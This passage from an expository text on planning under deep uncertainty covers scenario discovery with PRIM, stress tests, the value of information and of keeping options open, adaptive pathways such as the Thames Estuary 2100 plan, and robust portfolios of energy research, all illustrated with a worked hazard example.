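| 9 | $p$ below 0.39 | 87% | 81% |
| 11 | $p$ below 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 12 | $p$ below 0.28 | 78% | 100% |

The twelfth cut goes slightly too far, because restricting fails for every $p$ up to 0.3. After peeling, PRIM tries adding small slices back, a stage called pasting. Moving the edge out to 0.3 keeps the density at 100% and raises the coverage to about 83%. The plan's main assumption is therefore the probability of the hazard, since restricting fails whenever $p$ is below 0.3, regardless of how good the safeguard is.

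To explain the other 17% of failures, the analyst can set aside the futures in the first box and run PRIM again. These failures all involve a very reliable safeguard. The second box, "$p$ above 0.3 and $q$ above 0.9", has a density of 78% and brings the total coverage to 98%. Its density is lower because the failures have a curved boundary, which a box cannot follow exactly.

PRIM needs an adjustment when some inputs are categories. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, illustrate this with 110 simulated cases, 30 of them of interest. One input is numeric and the other has three categories. Removing a whole category discards far more data than trimming the numeric input. The simplest rule is to choose whichever cut leaves the highest density of cases of interest, which here removes a category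 and loses five of those cases. If PRIM instead divides the increase in density by the number of cases removed, it trims the numeric input. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that such rules led to better descriptions of the data.

A box also has to be simple enough for people to use. One well-known application tested a policy to get 25% of US electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The analysts varied nine inputs and looked for futures with unacceptably high costs. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software, repeats this analysis with 882 runs, 89 of which have such costs. PRIM's first box has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, but it restricts six inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each involving two or three uncertainties. An analyst might therefore choose an earlier box on the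 peeling path, which is simpler to describe but includes some futures in which the policy works.

Decision trees, the main alternative to PRIM, split the futures into smaller and smaller groups. They often have better coverage and density, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains that they can need so many regions that the result is hard to interpret.

### Comparing and revising plans

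Once the analyst has found the box, she can work out how probable it must be for another action to look better. Suppose someone gives the box "$p$ below 0.3" a probability $w$, spread evenly within it, and spreads the remaining probability evenly outside it. The average $p$ is then 0.15 inside and 0.65 outside, so carrying on has an expected loss of $65 - 50w$. If $w$ is above 0.5, this is lower than the loss of 40 from restricting. The parties therefore only need to agree on whether $w$ is above 0.5.

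The box shows that restricting fails mainly when the hazard is unlikely. The decision maker could therefore improve the plan by first using the hazard test that is right 80% of the time, then restricting if it is positive and carrying on if it is negative. If the test adds 2 to the loss, this plan has an expected loss of $10 + 44p$.

| Plan | Share of the square where it fails | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
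| Carry on | 53% | Mostly where the hazard is more likely than not |
| Install | 67% | Unlikely hazard or poor safeguard |
| Restrict | 36% | Unlikely hazard or nearly perfect safeguard |
| Test, then restrict or carry on | 12% | Very likely hazard, or likely hazard and good safeguard |

Switching to a plan that tests first removes every failure at low $p$, but a second round of stress testing would reveal new ones when $p$ is above 0.91. At $p = 0.95$, the plan's expected loss is 51.8, because the test uses resources and may miss a hazard that is almost certainly there.

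Robustness usually involves a trade-off of this kind. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, studied a hypothetical town that has to decide how much pollution to release into a lake, which could suffer permanent damage. They compared three computer search methods for finding good plans. The first optimised plans for a single reference future, the second repeated the search for several difficult futures, and the third optimised robustness across many futures at once. The more the search considered robustness, the better the plans held up across a wide range of futures and the worse they did in the reference futures. They considered the second method a practical compromise.

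### A water plan for Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of Southern California. In 2005 it adopted a long-range plan to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

Lempert and colleagues describe how the analysts used a computer model of the region's water supply to simulate the plan to 2030 in 200 futures. These differed in the climate, the agency's success in meeting its groundwater and recycling goals, the cost of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. By this standard, the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

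The analysts then searched for the conditions behind the failures. Of six uncertain inputs, three were responsible, and only in combination:

- precipitation falls by 10% or more;
- the amount of precipitation that reaches the aquifers falls by 3% or more;
- climate change reduces water imports by more than expected.

The agency used this result to decide what to do immediately and what it could postpone. If it kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and responded if it was, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this approach and also expanded water recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The analysts ranked the options by difficulty because they had no better data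 on what the options would cost.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build agreement among customers and local groups, including people who doubted climate change. That is plausible, because someone who thinks a dry future is unlikely can still accept that the plan would fail in one. But Lempert and colleagues developed the method, and they don't compare the outcome with what the agency would have done after an ordinary analysis.

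The failure counts also depend on the sample. If the plan failed only when all three conditions held, at least 120 of the 200 futures must have met all three, so the sample contained many unfavourable futures. The 60% failure rate is therefore not a forecast. The fall from 120 to 25 is better evidence because the analysts tested both plans on the same futures, though this comparison still counts every future equally.

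### Turning a broken assumption into a research question

A stress test helps someone choosing research mainly because it can reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few without requiring agreed probabilities. It can also find uncertainties that matter in combination. A funder who valued each of the three questions about water separately might overlook all of them, just as valuing two coin tosses separately made both look worthless. If the plan fails only when all three conditions hold, strong evidence against any one of them would remove the concern, so researchers could start with whichever is easiest to study.

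A stress test can identify the assumptions that matter most to a plan without showing whether anyone can find out if they are true. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing this programme in 2007, RAND tested whether it would save taxpayers money. Of 17 uncertain inputs, the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate.

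The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would compensate none of these losses, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption about compensation would have led to the opposite conclusion. The finding was very useful for the debate, but it did not lead to an obvious research project, because no study in 2007 could have shown what a future Congress would do.

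A stress test also does not always show whether resolving an uncertainty would change the decision. If analysts had tested one of the Swiss nuclear waste sites against a fixed safety limit, they might well have identified uplift as a critical assumption, even though knowing the uplift rate would not have changed the choice of site. Measuring failure by regret avoids this problem, because a plan has high regret only if another option would do better. But regret does not measure how likely a study is to lead to that better option.

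In the hazard example, suppose $p$ is the share of similar sites that have the hazard and $q$ is the share of safeguards that work. Surveys could reveal either share, though not whether the hazard is real at this particular site. Someone who considers every point in the square equally likely would restrict, with an expected loss of 40. If a survey revealed $p$, she would carry on whenever it was below 0.4. If another revealed $q$, she would install the safeguard whenever it was above 0.7. The two surveys are worth

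$$\int_0^{0.4}(40-100p)\,dp = 8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_{0.7}^{1}\left[15-50(1-q)\right]dq = 2.25$$

so the hazard survey should come first, as the box suggested. But suppose she gives the box "$p$ below 0.3" a probability of only 3% and spreads the rest of her beliefs evenly. The hazard survey is then worth 1.4 and the safeguard survey 1.8. The order has changed, although the box still has a coverage of 83% and a density of 100%. Coverage counts simulated futures, so it cannot show how probable they are.

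A value-of-information step can therefore follow the stress test. The analyst takes the inputs that define the boxes, removes any that no feasible study could clarify before the decision, and values studies of the rest over the set of priors, as in the chemotherapy example. The stress test makes this easier because fewer inputs need probabilities. She should still check some inputs that PRIM left out, because they may matter to the choice between other plans.

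It is better to value research after revising the plan, because a good revision can make research less necessary. If the decision maker can use the 80% test before acting, the value of the hazard survey under even beliefs falls from 8 to 3.1. An agency that valued research using its original plan could pay for a survey that it hardly needs under the new one.

### How far the results depend on the analyst's choices

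Critics of stress tests most often question the ranges that analysts sample, the definition of failure and the model itself. The hazard example is simple enough to show how much each of these matters.

| Change to the stress test | Share of futures that fail | Box | Coverage of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | $p$ below 0.3 | 83% |
| Sample $q$ only from 0.8 to 1 | 60% | $p$ below 0.3 | 50% |
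| Sample $p$ only from 0.3 to 1 | 9% | None based on $p$ alone | – |
| Count regret above 5 as failure | 45% | $p$ below 0.35 | 77% |
| Count regret above 15 as failure | 25% | $p$ below 0.25 | 100% |
| Add a dangerous substitute to the model | 61% | $p$ below 0.45 | 74% |

The choice of range can change which assumption looks most important. If the analyst considers only reliable safeguards, the hazard accounts for just half of the failures. If she rules out any $p$ below 0.3, all the remaining failures depend on the safeguard. This is a serious problem for a research agenda because experts may dismiss the values that would break a plan.

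Supporters of RDM can reply that the sample is not a set of probabilities and that the conditions in a box do not depend on it. For example, restricting fails when $p$ is below 0.3 whatever range the analyst uses for $q$. The reply is correct about the box, but it doesn't justify using coverage to rank research questions. Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing wide ranges and checking whether the same inputs matter when the ranges change.

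The definition of failure has a less obvious effect. With a regret limit of 15, the safeguard drops out of the results. Installing it always costs at least 25, so its advantage over restricting can never exceed 15. An analyst who used only this limit would conclude that research on the safeguard was irrelevant, even though a nearly perfect safeguard could save almost 15. In RDM, the people responsible for the decision set the limit openly, as the California water agency did. They should also try several limits, since agreeing on a limit does not make the result less sensitive to it.

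Errors in the model are harder to detect. The last row of the table adds the dangerous substitute from the previous section. Restricting then has a higher expected loss, 55, and fails in 61% of futures instead of 36%. Running the original model a million times would not reveal this, because the substitute is not in it.

One response is to compare policies across models with different structures without giving each model a probability, as *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does for climate policy. Analysts can then see which differences between the models affect the choice of policy, and those differences are good candidates for research. The comparison protects against an error in one model, but not against an omission that all the models share.

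PRIM can also miss the best box, because it makes the best available cut at each step and can get stuck with a box that no small change would improve. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, describe this as a usual weakness of such searches. Boxes also fit badly when failures depend on a combination of inputs such as $p(1-q)$. On artificial shapes with known answers, ter Horst and colleagues found that an algorithm that can make slanted cuts did no better than PRIM or ordinary decision trees. Slanted cuts are also harder to explain, because each one combines several inputs in a weighted sum. When analysts know the structure of a problem, they can instead give PRIM the combination as an extra input. In the hazard example, adding $p(1-q)$ would let two conditions, $p$ below 0.3 and $p(1-q)$ below 0.05, describe the failures exactly.

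## Acting now, waiting for results and revising later

So far, every study in the hazard example has produced results before the decision maker had to act. Real research takes time, and the hazard may strike before the results arrive. A study's value therefore depends on how soon it produces results, how dangerous it is to wait and whether she can later undo what she does today.

Suppose a conclusive study of the hazard takes one period, and let $w$ be the probability that a real hazard strikes during that period. If it strikes, she loses 100. If it doesn't and the study finds that the hazard is real, she restricts the activity for good and loses 40, the same as if she had restricted it at the start. At $p = 0.5$, carrying on while she waits has an expected loss of

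$$0.5\,[100w + 40(1-w)] = 20 + 30w$$

which is 23 at $w = 0.1$.

She could also restrict at once and lift the restriction if the study finds no hazard. If one period of restriction brings a loss of 8, and the full loss of 40 already includes it, the expected loss is $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 8 = 24$. Carrying on while she waits is therefore better only if $w$ is below about 0.13.

If she can't lift a restriction, restricting now loses 40 for certain, and waiting is better if $w$ is below about 0.67. Someone who thinks a real hazard has a 30% chance of striking during the wait should restrict now if the restriction is reversible and wait if it is permanent.

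A slow study can also be worth less than a quick but less accurate one. The table assumes that $w$ is 0.1 in every period and that she carries on until the study's results arrive.

| Periods until the study reports | Expected loss | Value compared with restricting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 9.7 |

The hazard test that is right 80% of the time has an EVSI of 10 if it gives its result immediately. A conclusive study that takes four periods is worth slightly less.

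### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a cost of irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that someone can either preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible. The future benefits are uncertain at first but become known at the start of the second period.

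Let $B_2(0,\theta)$ be the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and $B_2(1,\theta)$ the benefit if it is developed, where $\theta$ stands for everything unknown. An owner who preserves the land now can wait to see $\theta$ and then choose whichever is better. An analyst who puts average values in place of the unknown benefits assumes, in effect, that the owner makes both choices today. The *option value*, also called quasi-option value, is the difference:

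$$E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never raises expected loss. This holds even if the owner is not averse to risk.

In the hazard example, a permanent restriction corresponds to development. Suppose $w = 0.1$ and the decision maker carries on for one period without commissioning a study. If nothing happens, $p$ falls only to 0.47, so she then restricts anyway. Her expected loss is 43, which is worse than restricting at the start. With the study, her expected loss is 23. The option value is therefore 20, and all of it comes from the study. Fisher makes the general point that the freedom to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only if she is still free to act on it.

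Waiting also exposes her to the hazard, which adds 3 to her expected loss, so her net gain over restricting now is 17. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck call this kind of net gain "option value" when a firm can postpone an investment. Fisher argues that it is equivalent to quasi-option value, but terms cancel in his derivation only if the decision maker would postpone even without learning anything. Here she would not, and the two values differ. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) defines quasi-option value as the value of learning given that one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as a net value of preserving. The price of a study should be compared with the net figure of 17, because the figure of 20 leaves out the danger of waiting.

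Irreversibility can be a reason for or against caution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that both the benefits a policy protects and the money spent on it can be impossible to recover. For example, a fishing fleet is hard to convert to any other use. In the hazard example, an accident and a permanent restriction are both irreversible, and the decision maker needs an estimate of $w$ to know which matters more.

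Planners call the same idea real options. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of coastal protection in Campeche, Mexico. A high sea wall would not be worth its cost for several decades. Restoring a mangrove forest would cost much less and let the city put off the wall until it was needed, so the analysts treated the cost of the mangroves as the price of an option.

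Kalra and colleagues object that such calculations still require the parties to agree on probabilities and on the value of future options. The final figure does depend on that agreement, but some of the advice may not. In the hazard example with $w = 0.1$, the expected loss is $46p$ if the activity carries on until the study's results arrive, and $8 + 32p$ if it is restricted until then. For any $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the better of these has a lower expected loss than any action without the study. People who disagree about $p$ can therefore agree to commission the study if it is cheap enough. They may still disagree about whether to restrict the activity in the meantime, which is better only if $p$ is above about 0.57.

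### When "more research" is an excuse

Kalra and colleagues write that many people reluctant to act on climate change have cited uncertainty as a reason to wait. Critics of such delay suspect that the research is a pretext for waiting and that no finding would be enough.

The calculation gives a partial answer. Suppose the study reports on time with probability $r$, and the decision maker will restrict permanently if it doesn't. With $w = 0.1$, carrying on in the meantime has an expected loss of $43 - 20r$. If a restriction would be permanent, waiting is better than acting now as long as $r$ is above 0.15. If she could lift the restriction, restricting while she waits has an expected loss of $40 - 16r$, so carrying on is better only if $r$ is above 0.75. A vague promise of further research probably would not make $r$ that high.

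Someone who proposes to wait should therefore name the study, when its results are due, which result would change the decision, and what harm could occur in the meantime. A proposal to wait "until the science is settled" does not meet this standard. Kalra and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the effects of climate change may even increase with further research, so waiting for experts to agree could mean waiting indefinitely.

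The reply also counts against hasty action. If a good study is due next year and there is little danger until then, a regulator about to impose a permanent restriction would do better to wait. The figures also depend on $w$, and people who want delay will tend to argue for a low value. They should then have to defend that value, which is more specific than a general appeal to uncertainty.

### Signposts, triggers and pathways

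Over several decades, the sea may rise, cities may grow and defences may decay. A single study can settle whether a hazard is real, but it cannot establish in advance how fast any of these changes might happen. An adaptive plan commits people to a few actions now and sets out how they will decide on later ones.

In Dynamic Adaptive Planning, originally called adaptive policymaking, planners start with a basic plan and identify what could make it fail. They add *mitigating actions* against harms they expect and *hedging actions* against harms that are only possible. They then choose *signposts*, measurements to follow over time, and *triggers*, the values at which they will respond. If the basic plan is to carry on with the activity, a signpost might be the number of near misses, and the trigger might be five in a year.

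Planners prepare the responses, called contingency actions, in advance. A corrective action changes the plan, for instance by restricting the sites where the near misses occurred. A defensive action, such as extra inspections, protects the plan without changing it. A capitalizing action takes advantage of good news, perhaps by reducing inspections where there have been no near misses for several years.

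Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined this approach with a second one that concentrates on the order of actions. The abstract of *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* describes the aim as a strategic vision of the future, short-term commitments and a framework to guide what comes later. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP) works roughly as follows:

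1. Define success, and find the conditions under which the present policy would stop achieving it. These conditions are an *adaptation tipping point*.
2. Use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. A flood wall that fails after half a metre of sea level rise might last until 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another.
3. Find the tipping points of the possible replacements in the same way.
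4. Join the actions into *pathways*, in which each action takes over when the one before it no longer works.
5. Choose a few preferred pathways, and add contingency actions, signposts and triggers to keep them on course.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* illustrates the resulting map with a policy that begins to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the next hundred years in every scenario. Action B would meet them for only about five years. Action C would meet them for the full century except in one scenario, where planners would have to switch to another action. C may be a sensible choice if it is much cheaper than A and D and planners can recognise the bad scenario while they can still switch.

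Stress tests are used to look for the same weaknesses. According to the paper, the conditions under which a plan fails in Robust Decision Making are closely related to a tipping point. The paper finds that Robust Decision Making is more useful for discovering weaknesses and DAPP for arranging actions over time. Both methods largely assume that the parties agree on what the system includes and which outcomes matter.

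A research project ends when researchers have answered its question, such as whether near misses are a reliable sign of the hazard. Monitoring a signpost means counting the near misses year after year, because the number may change. If it reaches a set level, called the trigger, planners respond in a particular way. They need research to know where to set the trigger, and the trigger is useful only if they have prepared a response.

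### Setting a trigger

A trigger that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high delays or prevents a response. Suppose the decision maker carries on for one period with $w = 0.1$ and counts near misses, which occur at random and average one per period without the hazard and four with it. She restricts if the count reaches the trigger and otherwise carries on permanently. The last column assumes that a conclusive check one period later lets her lift a mistaken restriction, which reduces the loss from a false alarm from 40 to 8.

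| Trigger | False alarm if there is no hazard | No alarm if the hazard is real | Expected loss, permanent restriction | Expected loss, reversible restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 near miss | 63% | 2% | 36.1 | 26.0 |
| 2 near misses | 26% | 9% | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| 3 near misses | 8% | 24% | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| 4 near misses | 2% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.8 |

The best trigger is two near misses if the restriction is permanent, but only one if she can lift it, even though a single near miss would set off a false alarm 63% of the time when there is no hazard. A trigger that often gives false alarms can therefore still be a good one. It may not be if people stop responding to alarms, which this calculation ignores.

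A late response is harder to fix. Suppose a permanent restriction takes another period to put in place, and a real hazard has a further 10% chance of striking in that time. With a trigger of two, the expected loss rises from 30.8 to 33.2. Lowering the trigger to one would raise it to 38.8, because the extra false alarms would add more loss than the few extra detections would prevent, so she would need a sign that appears earlier.

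### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency and its partners first published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to manage the risk of tidal flooding in London and the estuary to the end of the century. The agency reviews signs of change every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of flood defences and the operation of the Thames Barrier. The Barrier is a set of gates across the river that the agency closes against very high tides. Each closure blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency limits closures to an average of 50 a year. To stay within that limit, it will need to raise the walls upstream so that the Barrier can stay open on more high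 tides. The plan fixes the height each set of defences must reach, and the reviews change only the deadline.

| Decision or work | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

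The new dates come from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. In 2012, upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach looked like the best options. The costs and benefits of all the options now look much closer to each other, so the agency is keeping every option open.

The count of Barrier closures would have been a poor trigger on its own. The Barrier closed 50 times from mid-2013 to mid-2014. A rule to act after a single year at the limit would have been triggered then, yet by 2020 the annual number of closures showed no statistically significant increase. An average prevents such false alarms but responds slowly. Rather than waiting for the average to reach 50, the agency therefore uses projections of high tides to estimate when it will, and works back from that date.

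In this case, the dates changed more because of research than because of the closure count. According to the 2021 review, the upstream walls might need raising sooner because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level rise and a higher estimate of present high tides. Tide gauges gave some support to the higher projection. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. The agency plans for the highest scenario in the official UK projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. If that proves too high, Londoners will have paid for some walls earlier than necessary. The agency considers this a reasonable balance, given how many people and how much property a flood would affect.

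With other indicators, it can be hard to detect change in time. Over the previous 30 years, 93% of the river flows that the agency analysed had increased, but it could not tell whether this was chance or a lasting trend. Planners can allow for this uncertainty by deciding earlier. In a diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on planning for the Thames, the decision date is the date when an indicator is expected to reach its threshold, minus the time needed for planning and construction and a further margin for uncertainty in the forecast.

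Planners can also underestimate how long the work will take. The 2012 plan allowed five years for planning the downstream defences, and the 2023 plan allows 10 to 15. Because the deadline is still 2040, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Moving the Barrier decision to 2040 likewise leaves 30 years to get the new system working, up from 20.

False alarms also matter from day to day, because the agency closes the Barrier as a precaution when forecasters are unsure whether a tide will reach the danger level, and these closures count towards the limit. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high tide forecast will be accurate to within 0.2 metres. If forecasts are less accurate, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier, so the benefit of better forecasting is whatever the agency gains by building later.

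The limit of 50 is a judgement about reliability and maintenance, and a timeline in the earlier planning paper assumes 70 closures a year. The plan also depends on many other organisations, because the agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. The agency has kept up its reviews, and in August 2026 it added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection. The plan's dates have proved adjustable so far, but the first deadline for raising defences is still years away, so it is too early to know whether the partners will build on time.

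The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, also uses adaptive pathways. Its Signal Group of experts watches for developments that might require a change of course. Deltaprogramma (2022) published an outside evaluation that recommended giving the group a visible place in the programme and reconsidering its mandate and the subjects it covers. Responding to a signal can be harder than noticing it, because an adaptive plan does not supply the money for the next step. DutchNews (2026) reported that in September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented a six-yearly review of the programme and called for spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. The infrastructure ministry agreed that carrying on as before "is not an option".

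## Research that creates new options, and portfolios of projects

A study of the hazard or the safeguard helps the decision maker choose among her three existing actions. Engineers could instead give her a better action, for example by making the safeguard cheaper or more reliable. A funder may have to choose between informing her and improving her options, and in the hazard example the benefits of both can be measured in the same units.

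At the starting beliefs of $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, she restricts and loses 40. If engineers cut the safeguard's cost from 25 to 2, the expected loss from installing it falls to 22, so their work is worth 18. If they instead raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected loss falls to 30, so their work is worth 10. Finding out whether the hazard is real is worth 20, as before.

Engineering that raises $q$ can be valuable even if everyone knows in advance how it will turn out, whereas a study of whether the safeguard works leaves $q$ at 0.6 on average and helps only if its result changes what she does.

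However, improving an action is worth nothing if she still wouldn't take it. Reducing the safeguard's cost by up to 5 has no value, because restricting remains at least as good. Each further unit of reduction is worth 1. Similarly, improving reliability helps her only if it rises above 0.7.

This threshold matters when engineers may fail. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of cutting the cost by 23 and otherwise achieves nothing. If the decision maker learns the outcome before she acts, she can install the safeguard after a success and restrict after a failure, so the project is worth $0.2 \times 18 = 3.6$. If she has to commit before the engineers finish, the project is worth nothing, because restricting is still best when the average reduction is 4.6. An analyst who used the average cost would value the project at zero in both cases.

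### Two meanings of "reduces risk"

When people ask which research reduces risk most, "risk" may mean the expected loss or the probability of harm. In the table, the decision maker always takes the action with the lowest expected loss, and harm means that the hazard causes its loss of 100.

| Project | Value at $p = 0.5$ | Chance of harm at $p = 0.5$ | Value at $p = 0.3$ | Chance of harm at $p = 0.3$ |
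|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | – | 0.30 |
| Settle the hazard question | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Cut the safeguard's cost to 2 | 18 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.12 |
| Raise its reliability to 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.03 |

At $p = 0.5$, the cheap safeguard lowers her expected loss but raises the chance of harm from 0 to 0.2, because she relies on a safeguard that may fail instead of restricting. The hazard study prevents no harm, since she would have restricted anyway, and its whole value comes from avoiding a needless restriction. At $p = 0.3$, she would otherwise carry on, so the same study cuts the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0. Greater reliability is worth only 2 at this probability, but it prevents more harm than the cheap safeguard.

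The extra harm at $p = 0.5$ is a price worth paying if 100 is the right figure for the loss. A funder who cares about catastrophe above all may think it should be 1,000. That funder has to predict what the decision maker will do from her losses, but judge the result by the funder's own:

$$\text{value to the funder} = E[L_F(a_0,s)] - E[L_F(a_1,s)]$$

where $L_F$ is the funder's loss, $a_0$ is what she would do without the research and $a_1$ is what she would do with it, which may depend on the findings. At $p = 0.5$, the cheap safeguard has a value of $40 - 202 = -162$ to this funder. At $p = 0.3$, the hazard study is worth 288, greater reliability 245 and the cheap safeguard 178.

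Such a funder should therefore find out how people are acting now. If they are carrying on despite a possible danger, research that might persuade them to stop is especially valuable. If they already restrict the activity, a cheaper safeguard could do harm unless it is also very reliable. Measured by the funder's losses, a safeguard that costs 2 is better than a restriction at $p = 0.5$ only if it works more than 92.4% of the time, so the funder could make that level of reliability a condition of the grant.

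A funder who controlled the decision and counted only the probability of harm would restrict every time and have no use for research, because restricting already reduces that probability to zero. Treating harm as a large but finite loss expresses the same concern and still lets the funder ask whether a restriction is necessary.

### Choosing projects together

Research projects, like studies, can substitute for each other or make each other more useful. The table shows what happens at the starting beliefs when the decision maker has the results of several projects before she acts.

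| Projects | Sum of separate values | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard study and cheaper safeguard | 38 | 20 |
| Hazard study and more reliable safeguard | 30 | 22.5 |
| Cheaper and more reliable safeguard | 28 | 33 |
| All three | 48 | 34 |

Making the safeguard cheaper does not make the hazard study more valuable, because she would still restrict if the hazard was real and carry on if it was not. The two engineering projects, however, make each other more valuable. Once the safeguard is cheap enough to use, she benefits from the whole increase in reliability, and the value of that increase rises from 10 to 15.

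Suppose each project costs 6 and the budget is 12. A funder who ranked the projects separately would fund the hazard study and the cheaper safeguard, together worth 20. The best pair is the two engineering projects, worth 33, although the hazard study is the most valuable on its own. Even with a larger budget, the hazard study would add only 1 to the value of that pair, less than it costs.

### Belief dominance

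These figures depend on $p$ and $q$, which the parties may dispute. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, propose a way to compare portfolios without choosing among the experts. It works as follows:

1. List the possible portfolios, so that each calculation includes the interactions between projects.
2. Calculate the expected result of every portfolio under each expert's probabilities.
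3. Remove any portfolio that another one *belief-dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good under every expert's probabilities and better under at least one.
4. See which projects appear in the portfolios that remain.

If $V(x,f)$ is the expected value of portfolio $x$ under belief $f$, then $x$ belief-dominates $x'$ when

$$V(x,f) \ge V(x',f) \text{ for every } f, \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one } f$$

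A project that appears in all the non-dominated portfolios belongs to the *core*, and the funder should choose it, because any portfolio without it is dominated. A project that appears in none of them is *exterior*, and the funder should reject it. The rest are *borderline*. Baker and colleagues take these categories from Robust Portfolio Modeling, an earlier method.

If new evidence rules out some of the beliefs, core projects stay in the core and exterior projects stay out. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest directing further research at the borderline projects. But adding a new expert can shrink the core. If the experts disagree enough, every project may be borderline, and the method then gives little guidance.

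The non-dominated set contains at least one best portfolio under each of the main rules for sets of priors, including the worst-case rule and minimax regret, because a portfolio that is at least as good as another under every belief cannot have a worse worst case or a larger regret. The set can also contain portfolios that are not best under any belief, which E-admissibility would exclude. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage, since negotiators may prefer such a portfolio for reasons that are hard to model.

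An earlier version of the paper, *Finding common ground when experts disagree*, proves that a portfolio that dominates another under each expert's beliefs also dominates it under every mixture of those beliefs. This is because a fixed portfolio's expected value under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected values under the separate beliefs.

This result must be applied with care when a portfolio includes studies. As the 80% hazard test showed, experts at both ends of a range can reject a study that is worth buying at a probability in between. The averaging argument fails there because each expert assumes a different action after the same test result. An analyst can solve this by listing each study with a plan for using it. If the test costs 5, the plan "test, then restrict or carry on depending on the result" has an expected loss of 17.4 at $p = 0.1$ and 52.6 at $p = 0.9$. Carrying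 on without the test has expected losses of 10 and 90, and restricting without it has a loss of 40 at both ends, so neither dominates the testing plan.

### An energy research budget

Baker and colleagues applied their method to government research on five energy technologies: solar power, nuclear fission, carbon capture and storage, electricity from biomass, and liquid biofuels. Each could receive low, medium or high funding for 20 years, which makes $3^5 = 243$ portfolios. Three teams, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), Harvard and the Italian research institute FEEM, had separately asked experts how funding would affect the technologies' future costs and efficiencies. The experts gave probability distributions, so success was uncertain for every technology.

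The analysts drew 1,000 combinations of costs and efficiencies. They used GCAM, a model of energy and the economy, to calculate what it would cost to limit warming to about 2°C under each combination. GCAM accounts for interactions between the technologies. The analysts then reweighted the 1,000 results to match each team's beliefs about each portfolio. They added the cost of the research, multiplied by four because money spent on research may cost society more than its face value.

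They report 13 non-dominated portfolios. All 13 have high funding for electricity from biomass, and none has low funding for nuclear power. The four in the table have medium funding for nuclear power. The last three columns show the total expected cost in trillions of dollars.

| Favoured by | Solar | Biofuels | Carbon capture | Research per year | Harvard | FEEM | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
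| UMass estimates | Low | Medium | Low | $47m | 22.7 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Equal weights | Low | Medium | Medium | $59m | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
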